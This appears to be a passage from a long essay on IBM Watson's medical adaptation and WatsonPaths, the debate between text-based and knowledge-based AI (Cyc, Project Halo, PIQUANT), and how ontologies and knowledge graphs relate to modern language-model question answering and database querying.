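The published figures don't separate the effect of the new components from that of the retraining. They do show that DeepQA's unadapted accuracy on TREC rose by about 16 points in two years while the team was mainly working on *Jeopardy!*, so much of that work must have been useful for questions in general. But TREC and *Jeopardy!* both ask for short general-knowledge facts that can be found in the same encyclopedias and newspapers, so a specialised subject is a harder test.

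### A routine for new subjects

*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes the routine that the team followed for *Jeopardy!* and proposed for other subjects. Engineers train a working version and run it on questions with known answers. Subject experts check the results and add any correct answers Watson found that were missing from the answer key. Researchers then sort the mistakes into classes, such as wrong answer types or missing candidates, and estimate the "headroom" for each class, which is how much accuracy would rise if all those mistakes were fixed. The estimate of what perfect relation detection would add to database lookup is one such calculation.

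If a class offers little room for improvement, the team moves on to another. Ferrucci and Brown call fixing narrow problems one at a time "mole whacking". Developing new algorithms was the most expensive part of the work, and they expected this cost to fall as Watson accumulated reusable components.

The routine depends on having many questions with known answers, which the team had for *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci and Brown write that without enough data it is "very hard, if not impossible" to develop general algorithms for a subject.

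### Watson and the Doctor's Dilemma

IBM found a similar supply of medical questions in Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition that the American College of Physicians runs for doctors in training. One question is which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is the APC gene. The question has the same form as a *Jeopardy!* clue, with "gene" as the type word.

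Eliot Siegel, a physician at the University of Maryland who helped IBM to train Watson, describes the changes in slides published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. IBM changed three things:

- **Content.** The team added medical textbooks, journals and reference works, including the Merck Manual and the study guides of the American College of Physicians. They had to balance reliability against recency, since a new article may be more up to date than a textbook but less well established. They also used the web-expansion procedure from *Jeopardy!* to collect more passages about, for instance, a set of symptoms.
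- **Training.** About 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions replaced *Jeopardy!* clues as the examples from which Watson learned its weights.
- **Components.** The team wrote new programs for analysing medical questions, proposing candidates and scoring evidence.

Medicine also has much better vocabularies than general knowledge does. The US National Library of Medicine maintains the *Unified Medical Language System* (UMLS), whose Metathesaurus groups the different names of one concept, so that "Parkinson disease" and "Parkinson's disease" lead to the same entry. The UMLS Semantic Network is a hierarchy of types, such as disease or syndrome, sign or symptom, and anatomy. Together they help with the two steps that caused Watson so much trouble in *Jeopardy!*, matching a name to an entry and an entry to a type.

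According to Siegel's slides, programs labelled the concepts in the medical texts with UMLS types before any question arrived, so that Watson could search by type as well as by word. This is close to predictive annotation, which is more practical in a field where specialists already maintain a list of the important types than it was for *Jeopardy!*

In *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues tested Watson on 188 unseen Doctor's Dilemma questions. The right answer was among the unadapted system's first ten for 49% of the questions (about 92), compared with 77% (about 145) for the fully adapted system. These figures aren't comparable with Watson's 70% accuracy on *Jeopardy!*, which counts only the top answer. By that measure, Watson's accuracy on this test could have been at most 77%.

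William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, welcomed the study but criticised it in The Health Care Blog's *In Which Dr. Watson Discovers Med School Is Slightly Tougher* for not comparing Watson with any other search system. When Hersh typed the three published sample questions into Google, the first result contained the answer each time. Three questions are too few to show that Google would have matched Watson on all 188, and the paper didn't publish the rest, so nobody could check. Hersh also wanted to know whether Watson gave doctors information that was new to them or changed their decisions, which a quiz can't show. The study is good evidence that adaptation improved Watson but weak evidence that the adapted system was useful in a clinic.

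### WatsonPaths: from quiz questions to patients

Doctors rarely face questions as compact as those in Doctor's Dilemma. An exam question might describe a 63-year-old man whose left hand began to tremble at rest two years ago and who now has an expressionless face and difficulty walking, then ask which part of his nervous system is most likely affected. No single document is likely to contain both this case and its answer. A doctor would first work out that the man probably has Parkinson's disease, then recall which part of the brain it damages.

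Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, asked medical experts to explain how they solved such questions. Many drew a diagram, with the symptoms at the top and arrows leading through possible causes to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar diagram, called an assertion graph, by asking Watson a series of smaller questions. In the example, it works as follows:

1. A program picks out the important facts, or *factors*, such as the tremor and the difficulty walking. It looks them up in a dictionary based largely on UMLS and gives each one a type, in this case "finding". It also interprets test results, so that a haemoglobin concentration of 9 g/dL becomes "low haemoglobin", and it marks findings that the patient does *not* have.
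2. A small, hand-made model of medicine determines which questions to ask about each type. A finding can be a finding of a disease, so WatsonPaths asks Watson which disease causes this combination of symptoms. The answers include Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease.
3. WatsonPaths also works backwards from the multiple-choice answers. One of them is the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain, so it asks in which disease that region is most likely affected. The answers include "Parkinson disease".
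4. A matching program uses UMLS to recognise that "Parkinson's disease" and "Parkinson disease" are the same thing. This completes a path from the symptoms to the substantia nigra.
5. Each link in the path has a strength, usually Watson's confidence in the answer that created it. WatsonPaths combines the strengths into a confidence for each multiple-choice answer.

The basic rule for combining them treats each link as an independent reason to believe the next statement. Suppose the tremor indicates Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8, and the difficulty walking does so with strength 0.4. The disease is then absent only if both reasons fail:

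1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88

If the next link has a strength of 0.9, the statement at its other end gets 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

The rule can mislead. Fever is a finding of Lyme disease, but it has so many other causes that it is a poor reason to suspect Lyme disease. The developers also tried a model in which diseases explain findings, which is closer to how illness works, but it did not detectably improve accuracy. They expected it to help only once the rest of the system was more precise.

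The model in step 2 has only about ten types, such as disease, anatomy, treatment and microbe, linked by relations like "treats" and "location of". The team called it the Emerald after the shape of its diagram. Watson used YAGO to evaluate answers it had already found, whereas WatsonPaths used this much smaller ontology to choose the next questions for Watson. Watson then searched text for the answers.

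### How well WatsonPaths did

The test used 500 unseen multiple-choice questions from commercial exam-preparation material, with an average of about five options each. Lally and colleagues compared WatsonPaths with the medical version of Watson, which took in the whole scenario at once, and with a simple text search that counted how often each option appeared in the 100 best passages. Independent annotators had identified 156 of the questions as asking directly for a diagnosis. The last column follows from the other two:

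| | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions | The other 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Watson, medical version | 42.0% | 53.8% | about 37% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | about 41% |

Guessing would score about 20%. WatsonPaths's lead over both systems it was compared with is statistically significant on the full set and on the diagnosis questions. It got 30 more questions right than Watson, 16 of them among the 156 diagnosis questions. The other questions often require a diagnosis before a further step, such as choosing a treatment, so there are more chances for error.

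WatsonPaths also had more reliable confidence, as measured by the *confidence-weighted score*. This score is calculated by ranking the questions from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy down to each point in the ranking. A system with one right answer and one wrong answer scores 75% if it is more confident in the right one and 25% if it is more confident in the wrong one. WatsonPaths scored 67.5% on the full set, compared with Watson's 59.8%. It also scored higher on the diagnosis questions, but that difference could be due to chance.

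According to Lally and colleagues, Watson did well when one phrase in a short question pointed strongly to the diagnosis. WatsonPaths did better when a second symptom ruled out the obvious answer, or when a long description contained many irrelevant details. They compared only complete systems, so the results don't show how much UMLS or the Emerald contributed.

Errors in the first step limited the later steps. The programs that extracted factors and the links between them found 65% of what medical students had marked by hand, and 71% of what they found was right. Training data was also a problem, because the team had no large answer key for the smaller questions that WatsonPaths generated. They used 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions instead. Each of those has one best answer, whereas a question such as "What causes hypertension?" has many correct ones. The Doctor's Dilemma questions worked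 better than the small answer key that the team wrote for the purpose, but the team didn't consider them ideal.

The scenarios were also tidier than real cases, since their writers gave each one a single correct answer among the options. The developers designed WatsonPaths so that a model of another subject, such as car repair, could replace the Emerald, but the published test covers only medicine.

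### Products sold under the Watson name

The day after the 2011 match, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. The scientist who had led the project urged caution inside the company, according to Lohr (2021) in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*. By 2014 IBM had opened a headquarters for the business in Manhattan, according to an article by Eliza Strickland quoted in Language Log's *Ouch*.

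The Watson name soon covered several products. *Surgical data science*, a scholarly review, lists one for filtering patient records in radiology and cardiology, one for matching patients with clinical trials, and Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. These products did different jobs from the system that played *Jeopardy!*, so their success or failure does not directly test DeepQA, and tests its type checking even less.

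An investigation by the health news site STAT, published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came entirely from training by human overseers, who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The product did not discover treatments in the medical literature for itself, although its publicity had led people to expect that it would. IBM replied that the system was in its infancy and improving quickly, that it saved doctors time, and that it would soon cover 12 cancers accounting for 80% of cases worldwide.

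A test in India found that its recommendations for breast cancer agreed with those of local experts in 73% of cases, which *Surgical data science* counts as a poor result. Agreement is an imperfect measure, however, because either the software or the experts could have been right when they disagreed, and some of the differences may reflect which treatments were available or customary in each place.

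The most expensive failure was the Oncology Expert Advisor at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The project began in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. It was supposed to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to IT Pro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put it on hold in late 2016. A University of Texas audit, made public in January 2017, put the cost at more than $62.1 million. The audit also found that the centre had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The audit examined procurement, so it is strong evidence of how MD Anderson spent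 the money but much weaker evidence of how well the software worked.

### What made medicine difficult

The best-documented obstacle is the state of medical records. According to Siegel's slides, IBM's developers examined the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2011. These were then among the most admired in the country and went back more than 15 years, but nobody could search them for a word such as "rash". Most of the information was free text, full of inconsistent abbreviations, misspellings and passages that doctors had copied from earlier notes. Each patient's list of problems could contradict itself, because doctors added entries and rarely removed them. Privacy rules required any analysis to take place inside the department's own network.

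A second obstacle was the shortage of training cases with known answers. Nobody may know which treatment would have been best for a particular patient, whereas a quiz clue has an agreed answer. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) describes how Paul Tang, a physician who worked for Watson Health, asked his wife's surgeon when she would return to her normal routines after a knee replacement. The surgeon didn't know, and Tang learned that most doctors have no information on how their patients manage at home. Without data on outcomes, a system has to learn from experts' opinions, as Watson for Oncology did.

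Reading the literature was not a simple substitute. Mark Kris, who led the work with Watson at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, said that what doctors take from an article and use in their care "may not be the major point of the study" (BigDATAwire, 2021). Watson's passage scorers have little to match when the useful point is a side remark in a paper about something else.

Fitting a program into a hospital's routine is a much older problem. Siegel's example is MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s with about 600 hand-written rules for choosing antibiotics. It proposed acceptable treatment in 69% of test cases, more than most specialists did, but doctors never used it in practice, largely because entering a case took over 30 minutes. Lally and colleagues cite reviews that found software for supporting medical decisions helps most when it is part of the system doctors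 already use.

A system without an ontology would have had these difficulties too. Better medical types might have reduced some errors in reading the records, but they could not have supplied missing outcomes or made doctors' notes consistent.

The business never met IBM's expectations. *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, June 2017) found plenty of promise but no clear sign of profit or substantial new business. In 2021, Lohr wrote that IBM had scaled back its ambitions for Watson. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

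## Does Watson's record count against knowledge-based AI?

Watson held mostly ordinary text, and most of its evidence came from comparing clues with passages, although people sometimes describe it as a machine that looked up answers in an enormous database. Direct database lookup put the right answer on the candidate list for only a few percent of clues. Type checking, the main use of ontologies, added about five percentage points to Watson's accuracy, which was roughly 70%.

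Watson's win was therefore not a win for *knowledge-based AI*, the tradition in which people write facts and rules in a formal language and a program derives answers from them. Researchers disagree about whether it was a defeat. Some conclude that text works better than hand-built knowledge, while others can argue that Watson never used the kind of knowledge that matters. Watson's designers consider formal knowledge useful as one source of evidence among many. One complaint is that nobody can settle the question, because no theory explains why Watson worked.

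### The case for text

*Sowa on Watson* (Durusau, 2011) reproduces a post that John Sowa, a computer scientist known for his work on representing knowledge as graphs, wrote a few days before the match aired. Sowa compared Watson with Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. He wrote that in less than five years IBM had taken some language-processing tools and a modest ontology and added machine learning, reasoning, statistics and, above all, terabytes of documents. He concluded that documents matter far more for commonsense reasoning than Cyc's millions of axioms do. He objected to Cyc's assumption that commonsense reasoning needs a huge hand-coded knowledge base and a powerful inference engine, though he did not think its ontology was useless.

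Slides from IBM (2009) support the same conclusion. Clues could ask thousands of different things about each of the many answer types, so a database for the most common types would "barely make a dent".

Sowa's comparison has a gap, however, because Watson and Cyc never answered the same questions. Most *Jeopardy!* clues ask for the name of something that has its own Wikipedia article, and text search is at its best on such questions. They seldom test common sense. (The amount of text was also smaller than Sowa supposed, at 59 GB in IBM's published tests.)

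Watson learned some things from text, but people wrote its parser's grammar, its rules for detecting relations, and the Wikipedia titles and links that its search depended on. When IBM compared its hand-written relation rules with a statistical detector, the rules did better. Watson used its training clues mainly to learn how much weight to give each score. Its record is therefore evidence for using text rather than hand-built databases to answer factual questions, but it is weak evidence against hand-written rules in general.

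### Cyc and the knowledge Watson lacked

According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), Cyc's builders use "knowledge" to mean mainly general rules that hold by default, such as that people love their children. Over four decades, a team spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of statements by hand, most of them rules of this kind. Cyc looks up most specific facts, such as a person's date of birth, in outside sources.

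One of their examples is a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc can work it out from rules like these:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children. The person therefore loves the girl.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what. The person therefore knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
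3. Such knowledge makes people happy, and happy people smile. The person is therefore probably smiling.

The triples in a database like DBpedia are too simple for such rules. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. In logic, the two rules differ in the order of "there is" and "for every". There is a person x who, for every Swede y, is y's king, but for every Swede y there is a person x who is y's mother. A triple links named things and has no variables like x and y, so it cannot state either rule.

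Lenat and Marcus don't discuss Watson, but by their standard its formal knowledge was thin. That knowledge consisted mostly of facts and type hierarchies that no single ontology connected, and Watson's deductions were short. On this view, Watson's record gives no evidence of what deeper knowledge could do.

One of Watson's mistakes in the match fits the argument. A clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of a gymnast. The answer was that he was missing a leg, and Watson said "leg". According to MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity", because recognising what is odd requires knowing what is normal. The article adds that Watson could not tell whether someone had written a sentence because it was true or because it was surprising. Lenat and Marcus point out that people rarely write down what everybody knows, such as that people believe cats can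 breathe. More text may therefore not supply this knowledge.

General rules can also save work by replacing many separate statements. The Watson team's disjointness statements for YAGO did so on a small scale, and Cyc goes further. If neither of two groups in the biological classification contains the other, Cyc assumes that they share no members. For 10,000 kinds of animal and plant, this single rule replaces about 50 million separate statements. Lenat extends the argument to whole systems in *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*. He says Google's search bar can answer 70 billion questions from 70 billion facts, while Cyc can answer vastly more from 15 million rules and assertions because it can combine them.

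His opening example is weaker evidence against Watson than against a search engine. Answering how tall the US president was when Donald Trump was born takes three linked lookups, and the Watson team designed its method for nested clues to handle such questions.

Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it understands English less well than a chatbot, and that it is often too slow. Independent evidence is scarce. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception of Cyc outside Cycorp, the company that builds it, as lukewarm, and suggests that its closed, proprietary design may be one reason. But two experiments from before Watson measured how well formal knowledge, including Cyc's, performed.

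### Project Halo: a textbook in logic

Project Halo was an attempt by Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, to build a program that could answer science questions by reasoning. In the pilot, which began in 2002, three teams, from the research institute SRI, Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise, had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal knowledge. Their programs were then tested on 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. Specialists translated the questions into logic by hand, so the programs didn't have to understand English.

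*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the knowledge bases answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly. This was close to the average human score. The organisers estimated the cost for each team at about $10,000 per page, or roughly $700,000 for the 70 pages.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, yet its system came slightly behind both, including Ontoprise's, which had started from nothing. Cycorp fell behind partly because its method for multiple-choice questions sometimes returned two answers, which earned no credit. But it also showed no advantage on the open-ended questions, some of which needed a little common sense. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that general knowledge would have transformed Watson, but it is limited. Four months may have been too short to connect Cyc's general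 knowledge with chemistry, and a chemistry exam requires little common sense.

In the next phase, subject experts entered the knowledge themselves, using Aura. An evaluation in 2008 and 2009 produced these results for the knowledge bases of the most experienced experts:

| Subject | Textbook pages | Share of the exam syllabus | Right answers on all new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
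| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |

Aura scored between 70% and 80% in every subject on practice questions that the experts had seen while entering the knowledge. Scores fell on new questions, most steeply in chemistry, where the expert had fitted the knowledge too closely to the practice questions and Aura could not store the step-by-step procedures that some new questions required. A separate team of three biologists in India later covered the same biology pages and reached 75% on the new questions. Gunning and colleagues don't isolate why the two groups' scores differed, since their working process, resources and conditions also differed.

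These scores also depended on users rewriting each question in a restricted form of English, often over several attempts, and splitting multiple-choice questions into parts. The users in the test knew the right answers and could tell when a rewording had worked, so Gunning and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what ordinary users would get.

Halo's percentages aren't comparable with Watson's 70%, because an exam question may ask for a calculation or a consequence that no document contains. Watson's method of finding a candidate answer in text and checking it would be little use on such questions. Halo therefore supports Lenat's claim that rules can answer questions that stored facts cannot, but only within a small subject and with people doing the translation.

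### Cyc inside an IBM system

Several of Watson's designers had already tried Cyc in PIQUANT, the question-answering system that IBM built before Watson. Chu-Carroll, Ferrucci and colleagues, in *Hybridization in Question Answering Systems*, describe a "sanity checker" that compared numerical answers with Cyc's figures and was meant to catch absurdities such as a 300-ton wolf. The system raised its confidence in an answer within 10% of Cyc's figure and discarded one outside that range. If Cyc had no figure, the check had no effect.

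One TREC question asked for the population of Maryland. PIQUANT's first choice was 50,000, from an article about nutria, a large rodent, which said that Maryland's population was 50,000 and growing rapidly. PIQUANT rejected that answer because it conflicted with Cyc's figure, and moved to the right one, 5.1 million.

Chu-Carroll, Prager and colleagues report in *A Multi-Strategy and Multi-Source Approach to Question Answering* that PIQUANT called its Cyc-based checker for 3 of the 500 questions in the 2002 evaluation, and that Cyc had relevant knowledge for one of them. The checker raised accuracy from 35.6% to 35.8%, a gain of one question. Adding two text collections had raised accuracy from 28.2% to 33.8%, a gain of about 28 questions.

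After improvements, the checker ran 16 times on the same question set. It rejected 122 wrong answers and no right ones, a far better record than the type filter IBM later tested in Watson. Yet it added only one correct first-place answer, since removing a wrong answer helps only if the right one is ranked next. It also confirmed three wrong first-place answers and four right ones.

These results are poor evidence about deep knowledge, because comparing two numbers uses almost none of Cyc's reasoning ability. They are better evidence about access to that knowledge. The checker was reliable when it applied, but PIQUANT rarely identified questions the checker could help with, and missed several it should have caught.

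PIQUANT also had a layer, which Watson lacked, that translated its structured sources into one vocabulary. For example, the link from "horse" to "mammal" is *genls* in Cyc and *hypernym* in WordNet, and the layer presented both to the rest of the system as one relation, "is a". Watson's designers therefore had some experience of building a common ontology before they gave it up, although no published test compares the two designs.

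### Formal knowledge as evidence

The DeepQA team drew a more moderate conclusion than Sowa. *Structured data and inference in DeepQA* calls structured sources a natural complement to text because they are more precise but narrower in range. Formal definitions also let a program derive evidence that is only implicit. Ferrucci says the team mixed methods because he expected no single algorithm to solve question answering. Researchers developed competing algorithms independently and used statistics to combine them.

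The PIQUANT results fit this view, and so does IBM's finding that the same type checker raised Watson's accuracy when used as evidence but lowered it when used as a filter. "Precise" needs some qualification, though, since more than a third of the YAGO component's positive judgments were wrong.

A defender of deep knowledge could also object that DeepQA's design limited what formal knowledge could contribute. The final ranking added up weighted scores, so even a complete argument for an answer would have counted as only one score among 550. The team chose components by how many *Jeopardy!* clues they helped with, which favours broad, simple checks over long chains of reasoning. Watson's results therefore don't show that weighing scores is the best use of every kind of formal knowledge.

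### A system without a theory

Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) make a different criticism in *Explaining Watson*, arguing that IBM's papers and patents explain how Watson works but not why. Zadrozny had worked on Watson's text collection at IBM. Linguists normally expect a theory of meaning, or *formal semantics*, to state what a sentence means and what follows from it. Watson had parsers and logical forms but used them to produce scores, and no theory covers the whole system.

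Zadrozny and colleagues ask, for example, whether type coercion is a fundamental principle or a lucky heuristic. A list of US presidents is easy to find, but a list of nineteenth-century presidents, or of presidents killed in a theatre, probably isn't. Watson's late type check avoided the need for such lists. Zadrozny and colleagues raise similar questions about searching by title, which might fail when a program has to assemble an answer from several documents.

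They also cite evidence that formal methods can help. Dan Moldovan and colleagues reported that a logic prover improved their system's performance on TREC questions by 30%. Moldovan's company, Language Computer, had the best system at TREC in 2002, with 83% of its answers right, compared with 35.8% of PIQUANT's. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that logic has no place in question answering. However, TREC's questions were plainer than *Jeopardy!*'s, and the 30% gain is measured only against Moldovan's own system.

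An engineer might reply that Watson needed no theory, since thousands of experiments measured whether each part helped. Some results also have statistical explanations. For example, the long tail of type words helps explain, without any theory of meaning, why late type checking works. Zadrozny and colleagues themselves are unsure whether Watson's style of language processing fits any formal semantics.

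A theory would be most useful for predicting where the method will fail. Nobody could calculate in advance how well DeepQA would do on medical questions, so IBM had to build the adapted system and test it. Four years after the match, Zadrozny and colleagues knew of no other team that had equaled Watson's accuracy. They proposed that researchers work out a theory together online, as mathematicians do in the Polymath projects, and test combinations of open-source components. A university class had already rebuilt most of Watson's architecture in 2014, so such experiments would be possible outside IBM.

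### Four separate limits

Arguments about knowledge-based AI often run together four problems that have different causes and different remedies:

| Limit | The question it raises | How much Watson's results bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | How much work does it take to write the knowledge down? | Little |
| Coverage | How many questions does the knowledge apply to? | A lot |
| Matching | Can a program connect a question's words to the right formal terms? | A lot |
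| Brittle inference | Does reasoning break down when a rule is missing or wrong? | Little |

Watson is weak evidence of how much work it takes to build a knowledge base by hand, because its team mostly used existing ontologies. IBM listed as a key assumption that large hand-crafted models are too slow to build, and the team never tested it. Halo provides better figures. Its biology expert spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page. At that rate, the whole exam syllabus would take about 2,600 hours, which is less than two years for one person. Wikipedia's 3.5 million articles, at one page each, would take almost 25,000 person-years. Hand-building may therefore be practical for a school subject but not for an encyclopedia. Cyc's builders reply that nobody needs to encode an encyclopedia if a program has the general rules and can look up the rest.

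Watson's evidence is strongest on coverage. The long tails of answer types and relations depend on the questions, not on how well IBM built its software. An exam has a published syllabus and medicine has standard lists of diseases, so a fixed ontology can cover more of what people ask there. But Aura did worse on new questions, which shows that an expert can cover a topic without anticipating what an examiner will ask about it.

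The need to match words to formal terms limits every system that takes questions in ordinary English, however much it knows. Sowa's post lists reasons that he credits to Ferrucci. The term "H2O" identifies a substance precisely, but "water" has an open-ended number of senses, and cataloguing them all would still not determine which one a writer meant. Watson often failed at this matching step, PIQUANT seldom got as far as consulting Cyc, and Halo left the step to people. This weakens the claim that deeper knowledge would have rescued Watson, because it would have had to match a clue to Cyc's terms before it could use any of Cyc's rules.

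Watson is weak evidence on whether inference is brittle because its chains of deduction were short. Long chains are risky when each rule is only usually true. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a six-step argument is free of errors about 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and even at 99% per step, only about 37% of them would contain no error. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this risk. To reduce it, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but Cyc would give more weight to a rule about the town where a particular Spaniard lives.

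Speed is a further problem for inference. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle apply to any question, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for chains of location and another for balancing chemical equations. Like Watson, it ended up with many narrow programs instead of one general method. But when none of its programs applies, a system that relies on deduction alone has no answer, whereas Watson could still rank its candidates by the text.

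## Do ontologies still help now that language models answer questions?

Within ten years of Watson's match, neural networks trained on text had replaced almost every stage of its pipeline. A *large language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can answer many factual questions using only what it learned in training. Ontologies are now mostly used to help such models use databases that their training did not cover, such as an insurer's records. Companies that sell ontology tools report large gains in accuracy, but an independent test from October 2026 found little or no gain for strong models. In the same test, an expert-made ontology was a poor check on answers because it flagged right ones almost as often as wrong ones.

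### What replaced the pipeline

In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues built DrQA, which found Wikipedia articles with a conventional keyword search and then used a neural network to read them and mark the words that answered the question. By 2020 other researchers had shown that a large enough language model could answer trivia questions without a search, using only its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. That year Patrick Lewis and colleagues combined the two approaches in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model reads them and writes an answer.

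A language model does much of what Watson divided among separate programs. Watson compared a candidate's YAGO types with the clue's type word. A language model has no such step because its training makes country names likely, and river names unlikely, after a question that asks for a country. Watson also had to match a name such as "Washington" to a database entry, and sometimes chose the wrong one. A language model interprets the name from the words around it, without picking an entry. But when its answer is wrong, a developer has no type score or matched entry to inspect.

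Developers who want several candidate answers from a language model again have to merge different names for the same answer. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* that often a model's top answer is wrong but the right one is among its 10 to 40 alternatives. An ordinary search for a model's most probable outputs tends to return small variations on one string, so they used a method that penalises similar outputs.

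Their next step resembles Watson's evidence scoring. For each candidate answer, a program finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between the candidate and the entities named in the question, and joins these paths into a small graph. A ranking model then scores the candidate using features of the graph, such as its density and path lengths, and a text description of the graph. This consistently improved the ranking in their tests. But they used models such as T5 and Mistral, which are far behind current ones, and a stronger model probably makes fewer mistakes for the ranking to correct.

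### What models know without looking anything up

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced one common test of a model's memory, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers adapted from an earlier OpenAI set. The paper reports near-perfect scores when models can use tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy without search had risen from 54.5% with its Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

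The 72.1% is close to Watson's 71% on *Jeopardy!*, but the tests are very different. Watson could consult 59 GB of text, while Gemini had only its weights. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the test, adds that the question writers chose questions that earlier models found difficult. The test's answers are also less varied than *Jeopardy!* answers. About three-quarters are dates, people, numbers or places, which is closer to the old TREC questions than to Watson's long tail of answer types.

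Many of the remaining errors occur when a model fails to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) analysed four million responses from 13 models and tried to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped it recall a substantial fraction of the stored facts it had otherwise missed. Watson's errors divided in a similar way, between correct answers missing from its candidate list and correct answers it ranked too low.

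Rare subjects are harder to test because there may be no existing questions about them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. They confirmed 68.4% of the claims, found too little evidence to judge 30.5%, and found that the sources contradicted about 1%. The undecided claims may be true but obscure, or plausible inventions. This was probably an easier test than answering someone else's questions about rare subjects, because the models chose their own topics.

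Watson used an explicit threshold to decide whether to answer. When Epoch AI asked current models the questions with no added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Adding an instruction to guess cut the average rate across the re-evaluated models from 15% to under 1%. How often a model declines therefore depends heavily on its prompt and is a poor measure of what it knows.

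AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult knowledge questions, penalises wrong answers, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score so far, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to more right answers rather than fewer invented ones. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, which slightly lowered its net score. Lowering Watson's confidence threshold for answering would have had a similar effect.

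### Writing a query over a database

A company's claims and payments are not in any model's weights, so the model has to query the company's database. It can write SQL, the standard language for querying tables, or SPARQL, the standard language for querying triples. To write SPARQL, it needs the types and relations in the *knowledge graph* (a collection of triples, usually with an ontology), and the simplest way to provide them is to put the ontology in the prompt.

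Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, compared SQL and SPARQL on 43 questions about an insurance database. They worked for data.world, which sells software for querying databases through ontologies. In the SQL test, GPT-4 received each question with the definitions of 13 tables. In the SPARQL test, it received the question with an ontology of claims, policies and agents. A mapping file linked the ontology to the tables, and data.world's software used it to translate the SPARQL into SQL. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with SQL and 54.2% with the ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with SQL and 36–39% with the ontology.

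The gain is large, but it doesn't come from formal logic alone. The mapping already specifies how the tables fit together, which GPT-4 had to work out when it wrote SQL, and the ontology gives business concepts readable names. An equally informative description in plain English might have helped as much, but the experiment did not test one.

Models have also improved at SQL since then. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the questions, 20 times each. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a *semantic layer*, a file that defines a company's measures (such as total loss), its entities and the relationships between them. The model only chooses the measures and categories, and a conventional program writes the SQL. The layer could express eight of the 11 questions, by calculation from their percentages:

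| Questions | Method | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer covers | SQL | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| | Semantic layer | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
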